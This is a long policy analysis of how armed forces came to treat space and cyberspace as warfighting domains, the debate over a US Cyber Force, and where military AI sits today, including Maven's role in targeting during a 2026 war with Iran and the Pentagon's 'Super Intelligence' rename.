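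Institutional interest also played a part, and the Air Force officers were fairly open about it. Thompson and colleagues write that senior policymakers had until recently assumed "a future of unimpeded action in space". To change that assumption, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies "actively educated key stakeholders" and built agreement around "a new, threat-informed narrative". The Air Force also faced a possible competitor, because members of Congress were proposing a separate Space Corps. In February 2018 its chief of staff, General David Goldfein, called the Air Force "the service that must lead joint warfighting in this new contested domain", Defense Daily reported. The government created the Space Force the following year anyway. CSIS attributes the near-simultaneous creation of the Space Force and a new Space Command to concern that space lacked advocates within the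 Pentagon.

Comparing the United States with NATO helps separate these causes. The allies relied on many of the same satellites and faced the same Chinese and Russian weapons, but NATO had no space service to build or defend, and it called space an "operational" domain. This suggests that dependence and the 2013 launch were enough to make space a domain, and that American institutions strongly influenced the choice of the word "warfighting". NATO's terms are compromises among its members, however, which weakens the comparison.

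### How the Space Force plans to control orbit

The U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting*, a framework for planners released in April 2025, is the fullest official account of what fighting in this domain would involve. Its central idea is space superiority, meaning that American forces can operate when and where they choose "without prohibitive interference" from threats in space, while the enemy cannot. Space superiority includes protecting soldiers and ships from an enemy who uses satellites to find and target them. An enemy communications or imaging satellite can therefore be a target even if it poses no danger to other satellites.

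The framework lists three kinds of offensive action.

| Action | Target | Means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orbital strike | Satellites and other spacecraft in orbit | Spacecraft that approach the target before attacking, or weapons that attack from a distance, based in space or on Earth |
| Space link interdiction | The signals to, from and between satellites | Jamming and cyberattack |
| Terrestrial strike | Launch sites, antennas, control centres, and rockets before or just after launch | Attacks from land, sea, air or space |

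Terrestrial strike is close to what Dolman's team was planning in the 1980s. Orbital strike would extend the fighting into space. For defense, the service describes escort spacecraft, counterattacks and passive measures such as decoys, spare satellites and frequent changes of orbit. It admits that the categories overlap. An attack on an enemy's anti-satellite weapon could count as an orbital strike or as a defensive counterattack.

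The U.S. Space Force does not expect to control all of space all the time. Superiority may cover only one region or last only for a set period, much as a navy may control a strait long enough to get a convoy through. The naval comparison is limited because a shattered satellite can close an orbit to everyone, while a sunken ship leaves the sea lane usable. In its framework, the Space Force treats such debris as undesirable because American forces rely so heavily on space. It says that actions to gain superiority "should not completely jeopardize" the domain's long-term safety. The word "completely" leaves commanders a lot of room, and the Space Force also warns them against rules of engagement so strict that personnel hesitate to act.

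The framework says that space warfare relies on highly automated systems that "filter or reduce human decision making", because of the speeds and distances involved. It adds that the service still needs to analyse how and when people should interact with these systems. Space also remains an enabler as well as a domain. The foreword calls military space operations the "backbone" of the other forces.

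### Did the label make war in orbit likelier?

Critics had begun warning about this kind of language before it became official. Earlier work by Dolman had urged the United States to dominate low orbit. Burris (2013) responded that a "logic of inevitability" about conflict with China could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Johnson-Freese and Hitchens made a similar case in late 2016 in *Stop The Fearmongering Over War In Space*. They pointed out that the United States already had every technology it feared in Chinese hands, and estimated that it spent more than ten times as much on military space as all other countries combined. A rival that saw the United States preparing for war in orbit would probably prepare too.

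The problem is worse because much space technology has both peaceful and military uses. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also damage it. Observers therefore have to guess at intentions, and official language is one of the few clues they have. In *Dominance in a Warfighting Domain Won't Get Us There*, Astorino-Courtois directly criticizes the "warfighting domain" label and calls the American approach "a textbook plan for escalating an arms race in space".

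Defenders of the classification reply that rivals had already acted. The Strategist argues that it "doesn't create conflict" and helps governments deter or limit it. Dolman adds that calling space a warfighting domain does not mean that war there is inevitable or that space belongs to the military. In his view, the term defines the armed forces' responsibilities in space, as "seapower" does at sea, and leaves the rest to companies and civilian agencies.

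China's launches of 2007 and 2013 partly support the defenders, because they came before the American change of language and so cannot have resulted from it. But the critics worried mainly about what would happen next, and that record is mixed. India and Russia both destroyed satellites after 2018, and in early 2026 The Washington Times reported that the Space Force was racing to deploy weapons to match those of China and Russia. That looks like an arms race, although these programmes might well have gone ahead under any name. The orbital war that critics feared had not happened by April 2025, when Breaking Defense (2025) reported the Secure World Foundation's finding that armed forces were using only non-destructive means, such as jamming, against satellites in current wars. On this evidence, the weapons matter more than the label, though the label may still have made it harder to argue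 for restraint in Washington.

### Two routes to the same list

Space and cyberspace became domains in nearly opposite ways. Strategy papers called cyberspace a domain years before Cyber Command existed, while people were still arguing about whether it was a place at all. Space was clearly a place, and the United States had operated military satellites there for half a century, and had set up an Air Force command for them in 1982, before its leaders settled on calling it a warfighting domain.

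Even Kreuzer, who rejects cyberspace as a domain, accepts space in The Strategy Bridge because of its physical conditions. But those conditions were the same in 1991 as in 2018, so they don't explain why the label came so late. By 2018, a rival had shown it could threaten the most valuable satellites, and American officials wanted forces ready to fight for them.

Armed forces value AI today, as they valued space in 1991, mainly for how it supports their other operations. The history of space suggests that AI may not remain just an enabling technology once an enemy can attack it. But satellites were already in a distinct place, whereas an enemy who wanted to cripple military AI would attack data centres on land or break into networks, both of which belong to existing domains. A threat like the one in 2013 would therefore give officials a strong reason to defend AI as a strategic asset, but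 a much weaker reason to call it a domain. If they do call it one, it will more likely be because the label is useful to them, as it was with cyberspace.

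## What domain status did to command structures

After the Pentagon began describing space and cyberspace as domains, it had to settle who would command operations in them and who would recruit and train the people to carry them out. Both domains now have a combatant command under a four-star officer, but only space has its own service. In June 2026 a Senate committee came within one vote of backing a service for cyberspace.

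### Cyber Command and its borrowed workforce

When Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009, he placed it under US Strategic Command rather than making it a full combatant command. It absorbed two smaller organisations, one for defending military networks and one for attacking foreign ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), it also drew people and equipment from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The command and the agency are both based at Fort Meade in Maryland, and the same officer leads them.

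In 2016 Congress authorised Cyber Command's promotion to full combatant command, which took effect in May 2018. From then on its commander reported directly to the Secretary of Defense and could argue for money and people on much the same terms as the head of Indo-Pacific Command.

Members of Congress have asked since 2010 whether one officer should hold both the Cyber Command and NSA jobs, but so far they have kept the arrangement. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* reported that the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 effectively preserves it by restricting Pentagon spending on changing it.

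The Pentagon began building Cyber Command's main body of operators, the Cyber Mission Force, in 2012. By 2018 the force had 133 teams and about 6,200 people. Some teams track and block foreign hackers who threaten the country, some support the operations of other combatant commands, and some defend military networks. The rest supply analysis and planning. The command won approval for up to 14 more teams in 2022.

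The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each raise their own cyber units and lend them to Cyber Command, which does not recruit its own. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, complained in a monograph that the United States had "no single entity responsible for cyber force generation", meaning recruiting, training and equipping (FDD, 2024).

Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the institute, described the consequences on a call with reporters that FDD (2026) transcribed. He said recruiters check whether applicants can do push-ups but not whether they can write computer code, and the Navy tries to steer people who do brilliantly on its entrance tests into running nuclear reactors. He had said for years that there were too few cyber personnel, until someone from the NSA pointed out that the headcount was closer to adequate than he had claimed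 and that the real shortage was of "masters", the most skilled of three grades. Pay made things worse, because two people with the same qualifications could sit side by side and earn different amounts if they came from different services.

Congress responded by giving Cyber Command "service-like" powers, which normally belong to a military service. Joshua Stiefel, who worked on cyber policy for the House Armed Services Committee for almost seven years, said on the same call that the commander had held authority over special pay and the length of assignments since 2017. No commander had managed to use it, he said, because the law requires coordination with the service chiefs. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a newer addition requiring the commander to set up processes for planning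 and coordinating budgets.

Stiefel believes Congress can't give Cyber Command more powers without taking them from the service chiefs. He has a reason to say so, since he campaigns for a separate cyber service. Cyber Command has started to use some of its authority to train, equip and field operators, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate ‘Cyber Force’ Builds, but Questions Remain*. But the 2017 power shows that a four-star headquarters can have formal authority over its workforce and still need four other people to agree before it can use it.

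### Two new organisations for space

The United States gave space its own command and its own military service within four months. It had closed its original Space Command in 2002 and moved the work to Strategic Command. It opened a new Space Command in August 2019 and created the Space Force that December.

The CSIS researchers who used a language model to redesign the command plan call this an "overcompensation" for weak advocacy, because it put two top officers in charge of one subject. They argue that this conflicts with the division of jobs in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. They also argue that each review of the command plan tends to add a headquarters, because any merger of commands creates losers who will fight it, and that every new four-star officer brings a staff of less senior generals and admirals.

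The Goldwater-Nichols Act separates supplying forces from using them. A Space Force that supplies people to a Space Command fits that division well, so the objection based on the act is weaker than it looks. If there is a problem, it is the Space Force's small size. Indo-Pacific Command combines forces from every service, so its commander does a job that no service chief could do. Space Command depends heavily on one very small service, and the senior officers of the command and the service have much less work to divide between them.

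The Space Force had an untidy start. Montgomery recalled that General John Raymond, its first head, was its only employee for several weeks. Its budget later fell by 5 percent one year and rose by 77 percent the next, which Montgomery blames on poor planning. Politicians from Alabama and Colorado also fought over the new organisations. Stiefel said that the service has almost as many officers as enlisted members and that this ratio is causing problems. Montgomery still thinks the country gets better value from its space spending than before, though he gave no figures for that.

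### The proposal for a Cyber Force

In August 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies set up a Commission on Cyber Force Generation. Its 22 members included former heads of the services' cyber headquarters and people from industry. Stiefel chaired it with Edward Cardon, a retired lieutenant general who led Army Cyber Command. According to CSIS, the commission was to examine how the United States could best organise and sustain a dedicated cyber service.

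In their report, published on 3 June 2026, the commissioners assumed that a president had already ordered the creation of a Cyber Force and wrote a plan for carrying out the order. They did not examine whether the country needed one, so the report is much weaker evidence on that question than on how to build the force.

Its chairs argued for the service in public, and their case rests partly on the word "domain". Stiefel told reporters that the United States organises its services by warfighting domain, and that cyberspace is the only one of the five without a service. He could not see why cyberspace deserved a service less than the other domains, given that American forces are in contact with adversaries there every day. Like the CSIS researchers, Stiefel appealed to the 1986 act, which he takes to mean that a command needs a service behind it.

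Stiefel's argument oversimplifies the history. The Marine Corps is a service without a domain of its own, and special operations forces have a command but neither a domain nor a service of their own. Goldwater-Nichols does not require one service per domain either. But the argument shows how the domain label can still influence thinking about military organization two decades after strategists adopted it. Once people accept that cyberspace is a domain like land and sea, the lack of a cyber service looks like an oversight.

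The practical argument for a separate cyber service is stronger, and it would hold whether or not cyberspace was called a domain. Cardon cited Admiral Gilday, a former head of the Navy, who said that recruiting cyber operators matters to the Navy but can never be its first priority, because it has a fleet to crew. Stiefel compared the present arrangement to the Army's handling of aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s and the Air Force's handling of space in the 1990s. In both cases a service neglected a field that was not its main business, and the field eventually got its own service. Cyberspace is now divided among four services, and it is not the main business of any of them. Montgomery said that, by most estimates, China has about ten times as many offensive cyber operators as the United States.

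The Congressional Research Service and Air & Space Forces Magazine give the main figures.

| | Present arrangement | Commission's Cyber Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who recruits and trains | Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps | One service |
| Size | About 6,200 people in the Cyber Mission Force in 2018 | 20,000 active-duty members, 3,500 to 5,000 in a Cyber National Guard, and about 6,000 civilians |
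| Ranks | Officers and enlisted members | Commissioned and warrant officers only |
| Money | $7.7 billion requested for cyberspace operations in fiscal year 2027 | $10 billion to $11 billion to set up, and about $20 billion a year to run |

Warrant officers are technical specialists who rank between enlisted members and commissioned officers. The commission wants two career paths, one for managers and one for technical experts, so that a gifted programmer can be promoted without commanding people. Montgomery imagines units in which half the staff are civilians, some with face tattoos or a history of marijuana use.

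The new service would attack foreign networks and hunt for intruders, but the Army, Navy and others would keep running their own networks. The commission's force would therefore take over the work of a fairly small share of the estimated 225,000 people the Pentagon has in cyber jobs of all kinds.

Stiefel told reporters that the start-up cost is "really not new money". The $7.7 billion is already in the budget request, with $4.1 billion of it for Cyber Command, and the services already pay the people who would transfer. The claim is plausible for the start-up cost of $10 billion to $11 billion, but it does not account for the running costs of $20 billion a year. Montgomery used $4.7 billion as an example of a full year's personnel bill, and adding that to the $7.7 billion gives $12.4 billion. Unless the running costs include substantial existing spending outside the $7.7 billion, Congress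 would have to find several billion dollars more every year.

### Objections from former commanders and outside experts

The best-known opponents of a new cyber service are Timothy Haugh and Paul Nakasone, retired generals who both led Cyber Command. They told a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that a new service would take too long to build and could become top-heavy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*. They also expected confusion over who would defend the other services' networks.

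Montgomery suspects that former commanders hear the proposal as criticism of their own record, and replies that the criticism is of the services that supply the command. He may be right, but that doesn't address the objection about time. The commission itself expects the force to take 12 to 18 months to reach its first operational capability, and during that period the officers who train today's teams would also be negotiating transfers.

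Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute raised a practical problem with a separate cyber service. Adversaries know that anything connected to the internet can be attacked from anywhere, so they increasingly put important military systems on closed networks. To get into those networks, an operator needs a radio transmitter nearby. Clark's example is the EA-37, a converted business jet that the Air Force uses to jam enemy defences. Cyberattacks can travel on the same signals. An operator on that aircraft has to work with its crew, and a soldier doing similar work with a ground radio has to work with an infantry unit. A separate service could lend people for these jobs, but it would take them out of the organisations that use them just as more of the work moves to the front.

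The Congressional Research Service reports a related worry that cyber work has already become separated from electronic warfare and psychological operations. The services used to run all three from the same commands, but often split them up when they created cyber headquarters. A Cyber Force could separate them further.

Two other doubts are about whether cyber work needs military personnel. Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the Pentagon should first work out how many cyber jobs require a member of the armed forces. Jen Easterly, a former Army cyber officer who later directed the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told the National Academies committee that it would not feel natural to have active-duty troops defending private American infrastructure, although she allowed that attitudes might change. If most of the work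 suits civilians, the case for a military cyber service is much weaker.

### Congress and the Pentagon in 2026

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed creating a Cyber Force in the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. Her amendment would have put it under the Army (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the amendment by 14 votes to 13, with nine Democrats and four Republicans in favour. The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap* reported that the main argument against it was timing, since Congress had ordered the National Academies to study the question and the results were due later in the year.

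Both sides of this dispute cited AI. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, said he was not sure the time was right, partly because AI is changing how people handle cyber security. Cardon saw AI as a reason to act now, citing Anthropic's report that Chinese hackers had used AI agents in their operations. He argued that only a force that can develop its own tools quickly will keep up.

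In the House, Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee proposed a very different Cyber Force in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ogles 2026). His model was the Coast Guard, an armed service that belongs to the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime and can come under the Navy in war. The Cyber Force would also belong to Homeland Security, and would come under the Department of the Air Force in a war or national emergency, or whenever the president chose. It would defend power grids and other critical infrastructure, investigate crimes and write some security regulations, while Cyber Command would continue to run offensive operations. Its leader would join the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Ogles asked for only $25 million, to plan the transition, and his amendment would bar spending on units until Congress passed another law.

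Both proposals treat cyberspace as a domain, but Gillibrand's would have strengthened the military's role, while Ogles's favored a civilian one. Ogles drew on the maritime domain, where a mostly civilian mission and a military one have long coexisted, and wrote of "cyber domain awareness" much as the Coast Guard writes of awareness at sea.

The Pentagon has been trying to show that it can fix the problem without a new service. In November 2025 it launched CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan to change how it recruits, trains and keeps cyber personnel. One part, a common bonus system, took effect on 1 October 2026. It rewards people for mastering skills in five jobs, such as cyberspace operator and network analyst, and was supposed to replace the services' separate schemes.

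The change would have cost some troops between $100 and $1,000 a month. *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a memo dated the day the new system started allowed people in the five jobs to keep the higher of the old and new payments until the end of September 2027. The Pentagon said that more than 21 percent of the Cyber Mission Force had gained higher qualifications since June and would earn more. So the Pentagon can impose a common standard on the services, though it needed a one-year transition to avoid cutting the pay of the people it most wants to keep.

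Cardon praised the effort behind CYBERCOM 2.0 but thinks it leads to an awkward arrangement. If the head of Cyber Command takes over most of the recruiting and training, one officer will command operations, do much of a service chief's job and direct the NSA.

Senators who rejected the Cyber Force still backed a bill that would create an Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks, who would serve as both the department's chief information officer and its principal cyber adviser. The change would take effect after two years. Two offices now disagree over what counts as a cyber operation. The assistant secretary for cyber policy says such operations belong to that office by law, while the chief information officer treats them as part of cyber security in general. The Senate Armed Services Committee also asked for an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organisation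 and resources for its growing duties. The same bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic systems.

None of this was law by the summer. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but the two chambers still had to agree on a single text and had apparently not published one by early December 2026. The National Academies study also appears to be unfinished. It will compare improving the current system, creating a separate service and combining the two. The senators who wanted to wait will probably use its findings to decide whether to change their votes.

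### China and Germany

At the end of 2015, China combined its military space operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and psychological warfare in a new Strategic Support Force. In April 2024 it abolished that force and replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs military networks. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping controls the armed forces. China classes them as "arms", which rank below its four services.

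Beijing has said little about why it disbanded the Strategic Support Force. The force's space and cyber departments had stayed largely separate, so the most likely reason is that its headquarters had become an extra layer between them and the top leadership. The change casts doubt on a recommendation that came up repeatedly in the output of the language model CSIS used, which was to merge space, cyber and electronic warfare under one command. The CSIS researchers noted that such a command would closely resemble the force China had just disbanded.

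Germany gave its cyber forces almost the status of a service from the beginning. In 2017 it created a Cyber and Information Domain organisation with more than 13,000 posts, most of them drawn from existing units for computing, communications, electronic warfare and mapping. In 2024 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced that it would become the fourth branch of the armed forces, alongside the Army, Navy and Air Force. The German branch defends and attacks networks and also runs them, a task the American commission would leave to the other services. Because Germany put so many support specialists in one organisation, it did not have to decide exactly which network tasks count as fighting.

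### What the new posts were worth

The Space Force is the clearest example of what a service can gain. The Senate committee's bill would raise it from 10,400 active-duty members to 13,200, an increase of 27 percent. No other service would grow by even 4 percent. The Space Force would still have only about 1 percent of active-duty personnel, yet its chief sits on the Joint Chiefs of Staff with the heads of the Army and the Navy, while the commander of Cyber Command has no seat.

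Cyberspace has done less well. The $7.7 billion requested for cyberspace operations is less than 1 percent of the roughly $1.15 trillion defence budget. That is still a lot of money for a field that didn't have its own headquarters until the 2000s, but Cyber Command has spent much of its existence asking other organisations for skilled people.

Leaving cyber work with the services led to some duplication. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Says Military Can Make Cyber Ops More Efficient* reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found overlapping training courses and 23 separate providers of similar cyber security services within the military. The auditors acknowledged that some overlap may be deliberate. A Cyber Force would probably merge many of the courses, but it would do less about the 23 providers because the commission would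 leave the services in charge of their own networks.

Domain status alone cannot explain why space got its own service and cyberspace did not, because American strategy papers had called both of them domains since the early 2000s. The Space Force was probably easier to create because fewer services stood to lose from it. Most of the military's space staff and budget already belonged to the Air Force, so Congress could create the new service largely by dividing one existing service. A Cyber Force would take people from four services, and each has its own reasons to keep them.

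On that test AI is in a worse position than cyberspace, because almost every part of the armed forces has some AI staff and wants more. AI may also have less need for its own service, since AI money can go through existing commands. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for AI in cyber operations in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million the year after, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The command also has a chief AI officer, a post it created in 2025.

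## Where armed forces place AI today

As far as public documents show, no armed force has formally declared AI a warfighting domain. The closest proposal is in a paper from INSS, a research institute at the Pentagon's National Defense University. The paper recommends that the Pentagon recognise "decision-space" as a domain, arguing that AI changes how armed forces compete because it structures human judgment at speed. But the proposed domain is decision-making, with AI as the means of fighting in it, and the paper doesn't bind the Pentagon.

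Senior officials describe AI as a way to improve work in the existing domains rather than as a domain itself. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all domains", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In November Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, promised "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

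The US Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, similarly treats AI as a tool for work that airmen already do, such as command and intelligence. The Air Force rushed to claim cyberspace twenty years earlier, but the note, which is only a provisional step towards full doctrine, makes no similar claim for AI.

Some academics think "AI" is too broad a category. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) calls AI an enabling technology and argues that people should judge each military use separately, not ask whether military AI as a whole is acceptable.

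### The American AI offices

AI was far from a strategic priority for the military before 2017, according to the Belfer Center (2025). The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April of that year. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and Maven's engineers trained image recognition programs to flag anything worth a closer look.

Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven's image recognition worked well but was of little use to analysts who had to switch between eight disconnected screens. The Maven team sent engineers to sit with military users and built software around the way they worked. As a result, Maven grew from a program that labels pictures into one that runs much of a headquarters' daily business.

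The Joint AI Center followed in 2018, to spread AI through the whole department. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it with three other bodies to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Organization* lists them as the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and Advana, a data platform that the Pentagon's comptroller had started. Only one of the four was an AI organisation, so the Pentagon was evidently treating AI as part of the larger job of managing its software and data.

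The new office began as one of the Pentagon's principal staff offices. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary of Defense moved it under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a change that the CDAO (2025) said would speed up AI adoption. Hegseth confirmed the arrangement in January 2026 as part of a wider consolidation of technology offices under Michael. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint AI Center, liked the logic but predicted friction because the lines between the offices had blurred, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*.

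Cyber Command moved the other way, from beneath another command to full combatant command.

Maven has also moved between offices. It began in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and in 2022 the department split it between the CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the CDAO to take over the main software platform, the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Feinberg also made it a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget, and asked Michael to consider moving it again, to a possible new office that would connect all the services' command systems.

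### The January 2026 strategy

The Defense Department, which has used the name "Department of War" since a 2025 executive order, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Hegseth dated 9 January 2026. The memo sets the goal of becoming an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wants staff to rebuild each existing routine the way they would have designed it with today's AI, rather than just add AI to it.

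The strategy works mainly through seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and a sponsoring organisation. The leaders had six months to show a first version to its intended users, and they report progress monthly to the Deputy Secretary and to Michael. The partners below are those the CDAO or Stanley has named.

| Project | Purpose | Named partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Finding new ways to fight with and against AI, including drone swarms | Special Operations Command, two drone organisations |
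| Agent Network | AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions | Indo-Pacific Command |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulations for developing tactics | DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years" | None |
| Project Grant | Making deterrence more flexible | Indo-Pacific Command |
| GenAI.mil | Giving commercial language models to all three million personnel | None |
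| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | None |

The CDAO leads the overall set of projects, but it needs combatant commands to provide military problems and users. Indo-Pacific Command, for example, co-leads two projects and receives money and technical help from the CDAO for its own planning tools. The projects that have spread fastest are probably the least related to combat. By May 2026, GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users, who had set up over 60,000 agents for jobs such as searching the US Code.

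Hegseth also ordered the rest of the department to adopt AI. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to appoint an "AI Integration Lead". Each military department, command and agency had to name at least three projects to follow the main seven. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed. The memo requires the CDAO to get new commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release.

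The CDAO's strongest power is that it can order any part of the department to release data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses a request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. This power suits a technology that depends on data held by others, and it gives the office influence over the services, but Hegseth gave the office no troops or operations to command.

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

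On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Under the order, the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so the official term now includes software they would not usually call superintelligent.

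The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, and the goal of an "AI-first" military became an "SI-First" military. Stanley, who still runs the office, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going". The Pentagon also announced a new logo, web address and social media accounts, and said that existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

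Less information about the office is now public. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and a deputy, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. Existing AI regulations still apply, since only Congress can change the law behind them.

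Trump's order changed what agencies call the technology but not its place in the organisation. To raise the status of military AI, he could have asked for an AI command or called AI a domain, as Hyten and Mattis did with space.

### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 1,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley told Congress that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had "enabled" these strikes.

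Palantir's Maven Smart System shows commanders a shared map of the battlefield. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted communications. Image recognition programs search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user can click the box, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, choose one and order the strike on the same screen. Staff used to need eight or nine separate systems for this.

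CSIS, Klare and American officials describe roughly the following division of work.

| Step | Software | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting intelligence | Combines the data on one map and marks possible targets | Check the labels and analyse what they mean |
| Choosing targets | Lists candidates and ranks them by importance | Select targets through a legal and military review |
| Matching weapons to targets | Ranks available units by time, distance and fuel | Choose a unit and order the strike |
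| Checking the result | Reviews damage reports and produces new target lists | Watch the effects on video feeds |

Maven also contains a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon kept using in the war even as it moved to drop the company in a dispute over terms of use. Image recognition can find a missile launcher in a photograph, while a language model can look for patterns over time in thousands of such finds and answer an analyst's questions in plain English. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said a language model can also help analysts work out what an enemy intends and develop possible responses. Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Decoder.

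Military officers have insisted that people stayed in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for the command, said that the tools produce "points of interest" and do not "make targeting decisions" (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026).

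These statements describe who had authority, but not how carefully anyone used it. An officer makes the final decision whether they spend an hour or ten seconds on a proposed target. The pace alone doesn't show how careful the review was, since planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran is unclear. In late November the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into a first-day strike on a girls' school in Minab.

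Stanley told Congress that AI had cut targeting "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two claims are compatible if they refer to different steps, with software finding and comparing options in seconds while staff still need hours to agree on a plan.

The claims about scale are harder to reconcile. CSIS writes that hitting 1,000 targets in a day was a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Cooper described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. If the United States could manage half as much then, the tenfold figure can't refer to the number of targets its forces could bomb.

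The larger gain is probably in how much work each person can do. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than wars, however. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the more recent war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

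The US military also uses AI for tasks other than targeting, and the list of uses is long and varied, as it would be for electricity. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Pentagon's logistics agency reports more than 200 uses of AI in its supply and maintenance work, according to RUSI.

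Hitting so many targets didn't win the war. By July Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Fighting was still going on in late November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quoted Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven made the United States much better at targeting, which it already knew how to do. The software was not built to determine whether hitting those targets would bring Iran to terms, which was a question for strategists.

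### China's "intelligentised" warfare

China issued a national AI plan in July 2017, three months after the Pentagon launched Maven. The Belfer Center notes that the plan covered the economy and society as well as national security. Chinese military writers put AI in a larger category than American officials do, as the basis of a new era of war. In their account, mechanised war depended on engines and armour, and "informatised" war on networks and precision weapons. They expect AI to be used in every part of the coming "intelligentised" war. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should speed up work on unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

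Intelligentised war is an era of warfare that spans every domain. Chinese descriptions usually place it on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in the cognitive domain, with AI as the means of fighting in all of them. In the cognitive domain, for example, AI could tailor propaganda to particular audiences or overload a commander with false information.

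Contributors to the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, have argued that the side with better algorithms will understand the battlefield sooner and decide faster, so its advantage will grow with every exchange. Some Chinese authors write of winning *zhizhiquan*, or "command of intelligence", modelled on the Chinese expression for command of the air. This comes closer to describing AI as a warfighting domain than anything in Hegseth's strategy, because it makes superiority in AI something to fight for in its own right.

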